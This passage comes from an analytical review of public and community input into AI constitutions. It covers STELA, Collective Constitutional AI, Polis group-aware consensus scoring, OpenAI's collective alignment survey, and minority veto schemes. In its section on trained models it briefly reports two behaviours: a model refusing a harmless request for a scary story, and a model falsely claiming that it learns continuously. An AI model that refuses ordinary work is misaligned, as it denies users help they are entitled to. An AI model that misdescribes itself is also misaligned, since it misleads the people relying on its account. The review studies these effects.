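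Merging removed about half of the codings, presumably because several communities had raised the same rules. Helpfulness ranked first before merging, with 20 codings to 18 for impartiality, but impartiality ranked first afterwards, by ten to nine. Factuality fell from 14 codings to five, probably because some of its rules had come up in all four communities. A rule that all four communities wanted therefore has the same weight in the final list as a rule that only one wanted. This suits a list meant to cover every concern, but a developer who reads it as a ranking will underestimate the support for rules that the communities shared.

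Some rules came from only one community. Latina/o/x participants wanted the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens" for undocumented immigrants. African American participants did not want it to infer race from skin colour, and Southeast Asian participants did not want it to denigrate a group's culture or customs. These rules are the most promising evidence for separate groups, since a mixed group might never have turned a general complaint about bias into rules this specific. However, an expert had already listed "illegals" as a theme before the Latina/o/x groups met, so their discussion may have only confirmed that concern. No mixed group discussed the same dialogues, so there is no way to tell which of these rules a mixed group would have missed.

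The sessions also provide little evidence about like-minded groups. The participants shared a background, but nobody selected them for their opinions or asked them to agree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that some members of a targeted group now use among themselves, recruited annotators through networks for Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women in AI. It concludes that such a community has no single shared opinion, particularly on a subject this personal. Nine Latina/o/x people can therefore point out a problem with a word, but they cannot establish what Latina/o/x Americans in general want a chatbot to do about it.

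### The unreported ratings

STELA collected ratings before and after the discussion, which could show whether discussion made the groups more extreme. A group would have become more extreme on a reply if its session's average rating moved further from the midpoint of 4 on the side where it started. Eight sessions with at least six replies each would give 48 or more comparisons. Bergman and colleagues report no results from either round of ratings in their article, but they offer the data on request, so someone could presumably still do the analysis. Regression to the mean would be less of a problem here than in the Finnish immigration forum, where the organisers had selected people for their strong answers.

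The ratings would be useful because discussion can change judgements even when the material stays the same. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) describes Street Review, a project on public space that collected people's judgements individually and again after small-group discussion. In several cases the discussion led people to reinterpret the criteria or revise their ratings. Suppose a STELA group had rated a reply at 3 beforehand and 2 afterwards. The resulting rule would be the same whether or not the rating had changed, since one objection was enough to produce it. But a developer choosing between two conflicting rules would want to know whether the strong feeling existed before the session or developed during it. The researchers would also need ratings from mixed groups to find out whether separating the communities contributed to the shift.

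### Letting participants choose the material

*CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) mainly criticises STELA's dependence on dialogues that its researchers had selected. Soni and colleagues asked two groups, 11 American students at MIT and 15 working professionals from India, to judge a chatbot meant to help high school students with history. Participants first learned the method on an unrelated example, then talked to the chatbot about historical topics of their choice. They labelled the values they saw in its replies and sorted the labels into clusters. In a final discussion, each group agreed on a list of "axes", or dimensions for judging a model, such as empathy or the quality of its sources.

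The students asked about the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X, while the Indian group asked about colonial rule and Kashmir, but their final lists overlapped. Both groups wanted the chatbot to identify its sources, show empathy and adjust the difficulty of its answers. The Indian list was longer, with 11 axes to the students' six. It also covered whether a reply told the user how to think, which school of thought it followed, and whether it caught a false premise in a question.

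Both groups also complained of "bias", but the Indian participants mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the students mostly meant racial and cultural framing. Merging the two lists by topic would lose this difference. STELA's impartiality rules could have lost similar differences, since they came from four communities with different histories.

The students shared a background, but their labels for the same short account of Thanksgiving ranged from "neutral but nuanced" to "racially biased". The students found that the final discussion had helped them reach consensus. The Indian participants were split on whether it had, with some blaming the lack of time and others their own inflexibility. The six students had met in person, while the 12 Indian participants had met online and lost time to technical problems, so group size and format may explain the difference better than nationality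 does.

Soni and colleagues asked each participant to rank the most important attributes before and after the discussion. They say the comparison helped to illustrate the effect of discussion on individual views, but they give no figures. CALMA, like STELA, therefore does not show how much discussion changed participants' views. It also had no mixed group and trained no model, and Soni and colleagues warn that neither pilot group was representative of a community.

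An axis is also less specific than a rule. The students' list includes the geographical breadth of an answer, but it does not specify whether the chatbot should concentrate on the user's own region or give a global view. A developer needs a position along the axis, which is harder to agree on than the axis itself.

### Community models

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that worked with Anthropic on the constitution that ordinary Americans voted on, gave communities working chatbots. Its annual review, *2024*, presents community input as a midpoint between a model tailored to one person and a model that suits the average user. Its *Community Models* describes how three groups used the system: journalists in Sri Lanka who cover technology policy, social media influencers in Nigeria, and the Second Life Project, a community of people returning from long prison terms.

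According to the software's documentation, collect-intel's *Open-Source Collective Constitutional AI (OSCCAI)*, someone first enters the community's name, a description, a goal and some initial principles. Members then propose more principles and vote on them, and the software uses group-aware consensus to keep the principles with support in every opinion group. It generates a constitution from these principles, which the community can edit. Without any retraining, the model considers the constitution for each question, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it before the user sees anything.

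In their constitution, the journalists asked for a model that could work in Sinhala, Tamil and English, explain local government, and follow Sri Lankan data protection law. The influencers wanted warnings about privacy and misinformation, respect for Nigeria's many cultural and religious norms, and local solutions before outside ones.

The Second Life Project's entry in the *Community Model Library* explains that therapists who work for the parole department may tell a parole agent what people say to them, so ordinary advice to talk to a professional can put someone at risk. The group asked Claude and ChatGPT what someone on parole for life in San Francisco should do after a drink-driving charge. Both gave what the group called "boiler plate" answers, much like the parole department's own. The community's chatbot was meant to recommend contacting a lawyer before a parole officer.

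The Collective Intelligence Project argues that a panel of outside experts would have been unlikely to come up with this rule. That is plausible, and a representative sample would include very few people on parole for life. But the rule already appears in the goal the organisers enter when they set up a model, which suggests they may have known about it before anyone voted. Interviewing one well-informed member might have been enough to discover the rule.

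It is also hard to say how much the constitutions changed the chatbots' answers, because so far there are only the communities' descriptions of what they wanted. The project recommends side-by-side comparisons with ordinary models in future. All three communities finished their constitutions, but members made little use of the chatbots afterwards. The Collective Intelligence Project gives several reasons: most people use AI alone and can prompt an ordinary chatbot to do what they want, and people find it easier to agree on a value such as respect than to say what a chatbot is getting wrong.

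The first explanation may not hold everywhere. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports a later test of AI systems on practical questions about Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt included local context. Neither a prompt nor a constitution can make a model give local information that it doesn't have. A community in that position needs better data or a way to test models, and the organisation has since put much of its effort into evaluations that communities help to write.

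The project also concludes that shared constitutions are most useful in institutions where individuals cannot choose their own settings, such as school districts, hospitals and courts. This seems right, but it weakens the case for drawing rules from single communities. Everyone in a school district has to live with the same tutoring system, so its rules would have to satisfy people of many backgrounds.

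### When one community's rules conflict with others

Bergman and colleagues noticed tensions within their ruleset, for example where being harmless would make a chatbot less helpful. The rule about "illegal aliens" could cause a similar problem. If a user asks what a law says and the law contains that phrase, the chatbot can't both avoid it and quote the law accurately. An exception for quotations would settle this case, and the Latina/o/x participants might well have accepted one if asked.

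Other conflicts leave less room for compromise. *Mod-Guide* (2026) describes separate online groups for two minorities in Bangladesh, Hindus and the Indigenous Chakma, each with 11 active members. Over a month, members shared social media posts that they found insensitive and that, in their experience, the majority saw differently. A moderation tool has to either flag such a post or leave it alone. "Localising" an AI model to Bangladesh as a whole would not help the minorities if it meant adopting the majority's view. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) instead proposes giving specific communities control over alignment for their particular uses. This works best when a rule affects only the people who made it, as with the Second Life rule about lawyers, which applies only to people who choose to open that chatbot.

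Drawing rules from a single community works less well when a rule harms outsiders or some of the community's own members. *Position* (2026) points out that many of the preferences AI companies leave out are not harmless local customs. In a country where most people regard same-sex attraction as an illness, a developer can either build a model that treats it as one or overrule the majority. The paper argues that developers should openly set minimum standards for factual accuracy, competence, honesty and the rule of law, which no consultation can lower. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that when values are fundamentally opposed, the developer has to make a moral choice and cannot treat the conflict as an optimisation problem.

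STELA's researchers faced a milder version of this choice. They write that people do not always have the most ethical preferences, and their consultations with experts revealed some conflicts between community rules and human rights or the law, though they don't say which rules were involved. They think it may sometimes be necessary to defer to experts to correct such problems. But they published the 38 rules without the experts' corrections, so the rules record what participants wanted and are not a specification ready for use. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a project on health chatbots that drew on STELA, brought practitioners in earlier, combining their views with data from communities when it set its criteria.

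One objection to a floor is that if the company sets it alone, the company keeps the power that consulting marginalised communities was supposed to share. It already has much of that power. The community models run on Anthropic's models, so a community's constitution presumably operates within whatever limits Anthropic has trained into them. Publishing those limits, with reasons, would at least let a community know in advance which of its rules a developer will refuse.

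Some conflicts above the floor can be left unresolved. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) kept only the criteria on which its participants agreed, and lists the loss of the contested ones as a limitation. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that lasting disagreement stays visible in the document. Similar labels on STELA's merged list could have shown which communities had asked for a rule and whether any had objected. The chatbot would still need a default for contested cases, but users and developers would know that it was only a default.

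## Votes combined across opinion groups: Collective Constitutional AI and later work

Unlike STELA's list of objections, a vote shows how many people agree with a rule. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a mixed sample of Americans voted on one another's proposals. The experiment shows what happens when a rule needs support in every opinion group, not just in the sample as a whole. Participants never talked to each other, so it can't show the effects of mixed discussion.

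### Who voted, and on what

The organisers set no quota for race, so nobody can check whether the 1,002 participants included the right share of Black or Hispanic Americans. They also admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because in pilots without this filter, people were often confused and submitted off-topic text. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had already heard of ChatGPT. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having discussed generative AI in the past month, and the people the filter excluded will also live with the technology.

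The researchers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution, so that the first voters had something to vote on. Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project cut the participants' 1,127 statements to 275. Some of their decisions were debatable, such as removing a proposal to keep people with a criminal record from using AI.

The 38,252 votes come to about 38 per person, although the published average is 34, perhaps because the total was divided by the number of statements instead of the number of people. The average participant therefore voted on about one in seven of the 275 statements, and the average statement received at most 139 votes.

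### How Polis finds opinion groups

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the software sorts people who have mostly voted on different statements. It records +1 for "agree", −1 for "disagree" and 0 for "pass". If someone did not vote on a statement, it fills in the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes. It then uses principal components analysis, a standard technique, to find the two directions in which the participants differ most, which become the axes of a map.

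The filled-in averages make people who voted little look more typical than they are, which pulls them towards the centre of the map. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each participant's position by

$$\sqrt{C/C_p}$$

where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_p$ is the number that the participant voted on. Someone who voted on 38 of 275 statements moves to about 2.7 times the original distance from the centre.

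Next, the software divides the map into groups by a method called k-means. It picks $K$ centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. Polis tries every $K$ from 2 to 5 and chooses the one with the best silhouette coefficient. For a single participant this is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the other members of the same group and $b$ is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. A value near 1 means that the participant sits well inside a group, and a value near 0 means that she is on a border.

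Polis never tests for a single group ($K=1$), so it will report two groups even when voters form one continuous group. The two groups in the Anthropic experiment therefore do not by themselves show two opposing camps. The votes on most statements were lopsided. Huang and colleagues gave each statement a polarization index, equal to 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. An even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The median was 0.25, so on a typical statement one side led by 75 percentage points.

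The limit of five groups also has a drawback, because Polis will often put a small minority into a larger group even if the minority's members vote alike. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, acknowledges that k-means is very limited in the patterns it can find, but values it because it is predictable and easy to interpret. That is a reasonable trade-off in a public consultation, where participants may want to know why the software put them in a particular group.

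Early votes also affect which statements later participants see. Polis is more likely to show a statement if many people agree with it, few pass on it, or it helps to place people on the map. New statements get a large boost that mostly disappears after about 15 votes. A statement that its first few readers dislike will therefore be shown to fewer people who might agree with it.

### Group-aware consensus

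Once Polis has its groups, it estimates how likely a member of group $g$ is to agree with statement $s$:

$$P(\text{agree}\mid g,s) = \frac{1+N_{\text{agree}}(g,s)}{2+N(g,s)}$$

$N_{\text{agree}}$ is the number of "agree" votes in the group and $N$ is the number of all its votes on the statement, including passes. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted, and keep it from jumping to 0 or 1 after a single vote. Group-aware consensus is the product of these estimates over all the groups $G$:

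$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g\in G} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Small and colleagues intend the score to help protect minorities from the tyranny of the majority. Suppose one group contains 90% of the participants and the other 10%. If 95% of the large group and 70% of the small one agree with a statement, more than 92% of all participants support it, but it scores 0.67. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The less popular statement ranks higher because the small group counts as much as the large one.

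A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. If 80% of each group agree and the other 20% pass, the statement scores 0.64 even though nobody opposes it. The score therefore penalizes rules on subjects people feel unsure about, and there are probably many such subjects with a technology as new as chatbots.

Huang and colleagues in effect included statements with a score of at least 0.723. The cut-off fell there because that gave the list as many ideas as Anthropic's constitution. The median score was 0.70, so fewer than half of the statements were included.

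The same threshold would be much stricter with more groups:

| Number of groups | Score with 90% support in every group | Support needed in every group to reach 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 94% |

A statement with 90% support in every group passes the threshold with two groups but fails with four. Organisers who used the same threshold with four groups would probably get a much shorter list. They could avoid this by taking the $K$-th root of the product, which gives 0.9 in every row of the middle column, or by filling a fixed number of places, as Huang and colleagues did.

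The number of groups can also change the order of the statements, and neither remedy addresses this. Suppose statement X has 88% support everywhere. Statement Y has 98% support throughout one group and 80% in the other, which is made up of two equal halves with 100% and 60% support. With two groups, Y scores 0.78 and X scores 0.77. If the software splits each group in half, X wins by 0.60 to 0.58, because the half with 60% support for Y now counts as a separate group.

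### What the vote left out

After merging similar statements, the researchers had 75 principles. Huang and colleagues give two examples of statements that failed because the opinion groups disagreed: that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and that it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Both were seed statements, so the researchers had introduced this conflict themselves. Other statements, such as proposals that AI should have emotion, should not give advice, or should be an ordained minister, failed because overall agreement was low.

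The researchers had labelled eight of their seed statements as potentially controversial. Only one of these, on conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart among the principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*. The other seven include statements about prioritising the needs of marginalised communities, respecting non-Western perspectives and protecting free speech. All seven were on the ballot from the start, so their absence can't be explained by nobody having thought of them.

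However, three statements about accessibility for people with disabilities won enough support to become a principle, and Anthropic's own constitution had nothing similar. A rule for a minority can evidently be adopted when most other people favour it too. The method is less promising for a rule that a minority needs but others find unfamiliar or divisive.

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlap. The public one puts more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and more often describes good behaviour than bad. Many of its principles are also vague. Under three of them, the model should choose the response that is "most acceptable", "most worthwhile" or "more convenient". These principles are hard to vote against, and it is unclear how they would settle a disputed case. Huang and colleagues take the high agreement as a sign that public participation could overcome partisan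 divides. But they acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. The votes can't show how much people would still agree when given concrete cases.

Merging also removed information about what people cared about most. Participants had submitted ten overlapping statements about bias and objectivity, which the researchers reduced to four. Keeping the duplicates would have given popular ideas more influence in training. In their 2023 announcement, Huang and colleagues say they debated whether to merge duplicates and are not sure they made the right choice.

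### How the trained models behaved

Anthropic then trained two models, one on each constitution, both the size of Claude Instant, its smaller model at the time. In the first attempts, a model would respond to "hey" by apologising for its harmful previous answers, because the training rewarded harmlessness far more than helpfulness. The team reduced the weight on harmlessness and trained again.

The final models were about equally capable:

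| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the better reply. The published accounts of the harmlessness result contradict each other. The paper's text reports these scores as harmlessness and calls the difference just significant, but then concludes that people found Anthropic's version slightly more "helpful". Its table labels the same row "Harmfulness", which would reverse the result. The 2023 announcement reports no significant difference. Raters most likely found the public model slightly less harmless. Under the usual Elo formula, a 22-point gap means they would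 prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time, so the discrepancy matters little.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The BBQ test uses questions that the given text does not answer, such as which of two people, one old and one young, had trouble with a phone. A model shows bias if it relies on a stereotype to answer. The public model had lower bias scores on all nine dimensions, which include age, race, religion and disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle on accessibility may explain the relatively large improvement on disability.

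This is encouraging, but the announcement describes the difference as small, and it comes from one training run per constitution. The public model may also have declined questions it could not answer more often, which would lower its bias score for reasons unrelated to disability.

The results on political opinion give some evidence for this. The OpinionQA test compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals. The public model scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower than the other for every political group, apparently because it more often refused to give an opinion. Its answers therefore resembled the public's less, even though the public had voted for its constitution. This isn't necessarily a failure, since the participants had asked for an impartial chatbot rather than one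 that shares their politics.

The public model was more forthcoming on questions of fact. It explained that the moon landings happened, while the other model declined to take a view. But some principles had effects that the voters may not have wanted. The public constitution favours the response that is "least scary", and the model refused a request for a scary story. Another principle favours responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered that it learned continuously, whereas the other model correctly explained that its knowledge came from its initial training.

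The problem in the last example probably arose when the researchers turned what people wanted into an instruction for choosing between two responses. People who want AI to learn from its mistakes presumably want it to get better, but the instruction rewarded the response that sounded more like learning, even if it was false. A few participants could have spotted this if the researchers had shown them sample answers before training.

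### OpenAI's private rankings

OpenAI's 2025 survey avoided some of this difficulty by asking about concrete answers. Participants privately ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. They could also write their own criteria for a good answer, which other participants never saw.

OpenAI compared the rankings with the Model Spec by having a language model rank the same answers according to the document. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

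Some of the 80% agreement may come from the ranking model's earlier training rather than from the Model Spec. OpenAI points out that the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document. OpenAI also chose all the prompts, and a different selection could have produced a different figure.

OpenAI used two approaches to look for changes to the Model Spec that would close the gaps. In one, a language model proposed changes and tested whether they improved agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The automated approach missed that people wanted a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the researcher noticed it.

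The company adopted a change clarifying that the model may write political content for a broad audience on any topic, including a particular politician or party. It declined to expand support for political content tailored to specific audiences because of the risk of large-scale targeted persuasion. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults, saying this needed more research and product work. In the last two cases, participants wanted a more permissive rule than the company was willing to adopt.

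A fair argument for overruling the participants is that someone who ranks four answers to one request has no reason to think about what happens when millions of people make the same request. But OpenAI could have raised this with the participants and asked them again, as the organisers of a deliberative poll would. It did not, so nobody knows whether the participants would have changed their minds.

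OpenAI also left disagreements among the survey's participants, about a third of whom lived in the United States, for later and concentrated on preferences shared across the sample. It did not require support in each country or opinion group, so a minority had less protection than under group-aware consensus.

A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of what pooling removes. It presents about 15,000 criteria that participants rated or wrote for 986 prompts. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion rules out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, while another calls for relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt, and it omits both of these. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge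 that it often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

They then tested both versions on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. The full version matched the crowd's average order for 75% of the pairs of answers, and the short version for 76%, so dropping the conflicting criteria did not reduce agreement with the average. But a view that few people hold hardly affects an average ranking, so this test would show little loss even if the short version ignored such views. A better test would measure how well each version predicts the rankings of the people whose criteria the short version left out.

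The scoring rule for the full version gives individuals a lot of weight. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Sixteen people who give a criterion an average of 5 out of 10 contribute $5 \times 16^{1/4} = 10$ points, the same as one person who writes a criterion and rates it 10. This helps people whose concerns no one else raises, but other participants have had no chance to judge those criteria, whereas on Polis they would have voted on them.

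### Grounded Constitutional AI

A more recent method, described in *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), starts from what people have already written instead of having them vote on the principles. One source is a dataset in which people explain why they preferred one chatbot answer to another. The other is a survey that asked which principles AI should follow in general.

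The two sources complement each other. People who compare everyday answers rarely mention safety, since most of the answers are already safe. Safety came up in 2.5% of the explanations but 10.7% of the general statements, and fairness in 0.7% and 11.5% respectively.

A language model first rewrites each comment as one or more principles. Software then groups principles with similar meanings, unlike Polis, which groups people. The language model summarises the principles nearest the centre of each group. For the general statements, Bell and colleagues use proportionally fair clustering, which is meant to keep the values of different sections of the public represented.

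However, the final selection may undo much of this. The software keeps only five principles from the general statements, choosing those whose groups are most tightly clustered as a rough stand-in for consensus. A widespread value will score badly if people express it in many different ways, and five general principles leave no room for most minorities. Bell and colleagues note that a real constitution could be much longer.

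They tested the constitution on 101 people. Fifty-one compared the whole document with one from an older method that infers principles from people's choices but not their reasons. About 80% preferred the new one, both for themselves and for governing AI in the United States. The other 50 people rated individual principles without seeing the full lists. They did not favor the new method's principles overall, and they rated the older method's as slightly fairer.

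Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution as a whole. That seems plausible, because the older constitution is almost entirely advice on style, such as using clear structure, and people can see that it leaves out ethics only by reading the full list. This is also a problem for Collective Constitutional AI, where people voted on statements one at a time and never on the complete document. But a list of style tips is easy to beat, and a comparison with the 75 principles that Americans voted for would have been more informative.

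The team also trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, on each constitution. The two versions scored nearly the same on knowledge and on the BBQ test for bias, even though only the new constitution has a principle on acting without bias. This is a reason to be cautious about the earlier result on bias, although the models and constitutions were very different. But when the researchers used 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, they found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of replies under the new constitution and 37% under the old one.

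Bell and colleagues call their constitutions only candidates, because the people whose comments went into them have never seen the principles. The researchers recommend that developers have stakeholders discuss and ratify a constitution before using it.

### Has a public constitution reached a deployed model?

No company appears to have released a widely used model trained on a constitution that the public wrote. The public model of 2023 was a research experiment, and Claude continued to use a constitution that Anthropic's employees had put together. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights. Anthropic also wrote the longer constitution it released in January 2026.

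OpenAI's models come closer in one respect, because the survey changed the wording of a document that the company uses to guide their behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among its mechanisms for public feedback. The public's role was limited to feedback, since the company wrote the document and decided which suggestions to accept.

Anthropic has suggested that Collective Constitutional AI could also tailor models to particular communities' needs. The Collective Intelligence Project's community models follow constitutions that community members wrote, but only as instructions to a model that Anthropic had already trained. Training a model from scratch on a community's rules would be much harder. Huang and colleagues doubt that they could have trained their own models without close help from the method's inventors.

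## How the choice of group changes the written rules

The rules a consultation produces depend on whose votes the organisers count together, even when everybody's opinions stay the same. An invented case makes this easy to see because it can vary the grouping alone.

Suppose that 90% of a country's people belong to a majority and 10% to a minority with its own customs. A company asks everyone to vote on two rules for a chatbot. Under Rule A, the chatbot assumes that users follow the country's usual customs unless they say otherwise. Under Rule B, it asks which customs a user follows before giving advice that depends on them. In the majority, 95% agree with A and 55% with B. In the minority, 40% agree with A and 95% with B. The company adopts every rule that scores at least 0.723, the effective cut-off in Collective Constitutional AI.

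| Design | Score for A | Score for B | Rules adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled vote | 0.895 | 0.59 | A |
| Group-aware consensus, minority found as its own opinion group | 0.38 | 0.52 | Neither |
| Group-aware consensus, minority spread evenly over two opinion groups | 0.80 | 0.35 | A |
| Majority votes alone | 0.95 | 0.55 | A |
| Minority votes alone | 0.40 | 0.95 | B |
| Separate votes, lists joined | 0.95 (majority) | 0.95 (minority) | A and B |

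The pooled vote weights each group by its size, so A gets 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895. Group-aware consensus multiplies the groups' support, so A gets 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 if the software identifies the minority as a group. If the minority's members are split evenly between two opinion groups, each group has the same makeup as the population, and A gets 0.895 × 0.895 = 0.80. The last column includes every possible outcome, although participants' opinions are the same in each case.

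Rule B fails the pooled vote partly because the threshold for adoption is so high. If a simple majority were enough, a pooled vote would adopt both rules.

The software may also put the minority in an opinion group with part of the majority. Suppose that 20 of every 100 participants are majority members placed in the minority's group, and that they like A as much as the rest of the majority does. Support for A in that group is then 77%, and A passes with a score of 0.73. The minority can block A only if it makes up more than about a third of its opinion group. Whether it does depends on how its members vote on all the other statements, most of which may have nothing to do with customs.

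### A veto without the power to add

When the software finds the minority, A fails even though nearly nine people in ten want it. It would fail even with much less opposition. With 95% support in the majority, A needs 76% support in the minority, so it fails if about a quarter of the minority, or 2.4% of the population, disagree or pass.

The minority has no matching power to get B adopted. With 95% support in the minority, B needs 76% in the majority, 21 points more than it has, while a pooled vote with the same threshold would require only 70%. Consensus scoring can therefore make it harder for a minority to add a rule than an ordinary vote does, because the majority is also an opinion group and can also veto the rule.

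Discussion might win over some of the majority, but 21 points is a lot. In Meta's forums, described earlier, the largest change in support was 16 points and most were under ten. Those figures don't subtract any change in a control group. Opinions moved further on some proposals in America in One Room, such as the savings bond for every newborn, but people there were abandoning an expensive idea after hearing its drawbacks. B's supporters would have to persuade people to adopt it, and about a third of randomly seated tables of ten would have nobody from the minority to argue for it.

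Under a fixed bar, a veto can only keep statements out. If organisers instead fill a set number of places with the highest-scoring statements, blocking A frees a place that B could in principle take. Group-aware consensus ranks B (0.52) ahead of A (0.38), the reverse of the pooled vote. In Collective Constitutional AI, however, half of the statements scored above 0.70, so B would have been far down the list.

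*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes that project as a kind of majority rule, because the chosen principles govern the model even when it answers people who disagreed with them. This description fits when the minority is spread over both opinion groups, because A then governs the chatbot's answers to minority users, most of whom did not agree to it. It fits less well when the software identifies the minority as a group, because A then fails even though a large majority supports it.

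But if the company adopts neither A nor B, the chatbot will do whatever its earlier training led it to do, which may well be to assume the majority's customs. The minority would then face the behaviour A describes, even though it had blocked A.

### How much a minority should be able to block

Under group-aware consensus, a minority with its own opinion group can block every statement on the ballot. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study a more limited veto. Each voter ranks the options and marks the ones that are acceptable. A coalition *S* can block option *c* if all its members find *c* unacceptable and

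$$\frac{\text{number of options that everyone in } S \text{ prefers to } c}{m} > 1-\frac{|S|}{n}$$

where $m$ is the number of options and $n$ the number of voters. A coalition of 10% must therefore prefer more than 90% of the options to the one it wants to block.

In the invented case, the 60% of the minority who do not agree with A make up 6% of the population. If they all found A unacceptable, they could block it only if they agreed that more than 94% of the options were better. On a ballot of 275 statements, they could block at most 16, so they would have to save their veto for the ones they minded most. That seems fairer to the majority than an unlimited veto, although few people would be willing to rank 275 statements. Dong and colleagues also designed their method to decide which options are permissible, whereas a constitution needs rules that work together.

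Dong and colleagues tried several methods on OpenAI's CoVal data, where participants could also mark any of the four answers to a prompt as unacceptable. One method accepted every answer that at least half of the raters found acceptable. In 50 of 319 cases, it let through an answer that a cohesive minority could have blocked under the formula. The veto alone let through an answer that fewer than half of the raters found acceptable in 52 cases.

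Their preferred method avoids both problems by dividing the size of the blocking coalition by the number of people who accept the option, instead of by the total number of voters. If 10% object and 90% accept, the coalition's weight is 10/90, or about 11%, so a small minority has only slightly more power than before. The weight grows as acceptance falls, and an option that fewer than half accept always fails.

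However, a minority in this test had to include more than a quarter of the voters to block an answer, so a minority of a tenth could never do so. This threshold follows from the formula because a coalition can prefer at most three of the four answers, or 75%, to the one it wants to block.

A longer list of options would give it some power. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes the same kind of veto for the Habermas machine, an AI system that turns group members' opinions into statements the whole group might endorse. The machine generates 16 drafts, predicts members' preferences among them, and uses a voting rule to pick one. Members then rank four such winners themselves. The paper objects that the voting rule will readily override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. It proposes defining the veto over a very large set of possible statements, so that groups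 of every size get some protection.

A large supply of drafts could also help a minority get something into the rules. Suppose somebody proposes rule C, under which the chatbot follows the usual customs but asks the user when the answer would be very different for someone who doesn't follow them. If 90% of the majority and 85% of the minority agree, C scores 0.765 and passes, even when the minority counts as its own opinion group. The minority's veto over A gives the majority a reason to look for a rule like C, but a single round of voting doesn't require anyone to do so.

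C could also fail by chance. In Collective Constitutional AI, the average statement got at most 139 votes, so a minority making up a tenth of participants would have cast about 14. With the small adjustment that Polis makes to each group's estimate, C would need 12 of those 14 people to agree. If the minority's true support is 85%, C would get fewer than 12 about 35% of the time. Organisers who want to protect a small minority should recruit more of its members or show them the borderline statements more often.

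### When separate lists are joined

The simplest way to get B onto a list is to let the minority meet alone, but the company then has two lists. If it joins them, its chatbot must both assume the usual customs and ask about them. The votes don't show which rule people would put first. People can easily agree with two conflicting rules when they see them one at a time. Since 95% of the majority agreed with one rule and 55% with the other, at least half agreed with both, as did at least 35% of the minority.

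Consensus scoring doesn't prevent such conflicts either. One principle in Anthropic's public constitution favours the response most likely to go along with questions "without filter". Another forbids advice that would help someone commit an unlawful act. The two conflict when a user asks how to pick a neighbour's lock. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently of the others, and they acknowledge that this left the trade-offs to the model. Joining separate lists probably causes more conflicts, because no voter has to accept both rules, but someone must also check the rules from a mixed vote against one another.

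*Living constitutions*, which proposes marking provisions as contested, would let the company keep A as the main text and B as a minority version with the same standing. Anyone could ask for this status, but they would have to show that the disagreement had survived informed discussion, belonged to a group and not just to individuals, and concerned values rather than facts. The same committee would draft both versions so that the minority's text was not worse written. This comes closer to a power to add, but half of the committee still has to agree, and the developer would decide how the model should act on a contested rule. For example, the chatbot might follow A by default and B in services for the minority.

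The paper tests the process only in a simulation of 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Even when everyone acted in good faith, the committee recognised only 82% of the genuine disagreements that citizens reported, largely because it could not keep up with its queue. This backlog could delay a minority's rule for a long time, whatever the rule's merits.

### Two real documents compared

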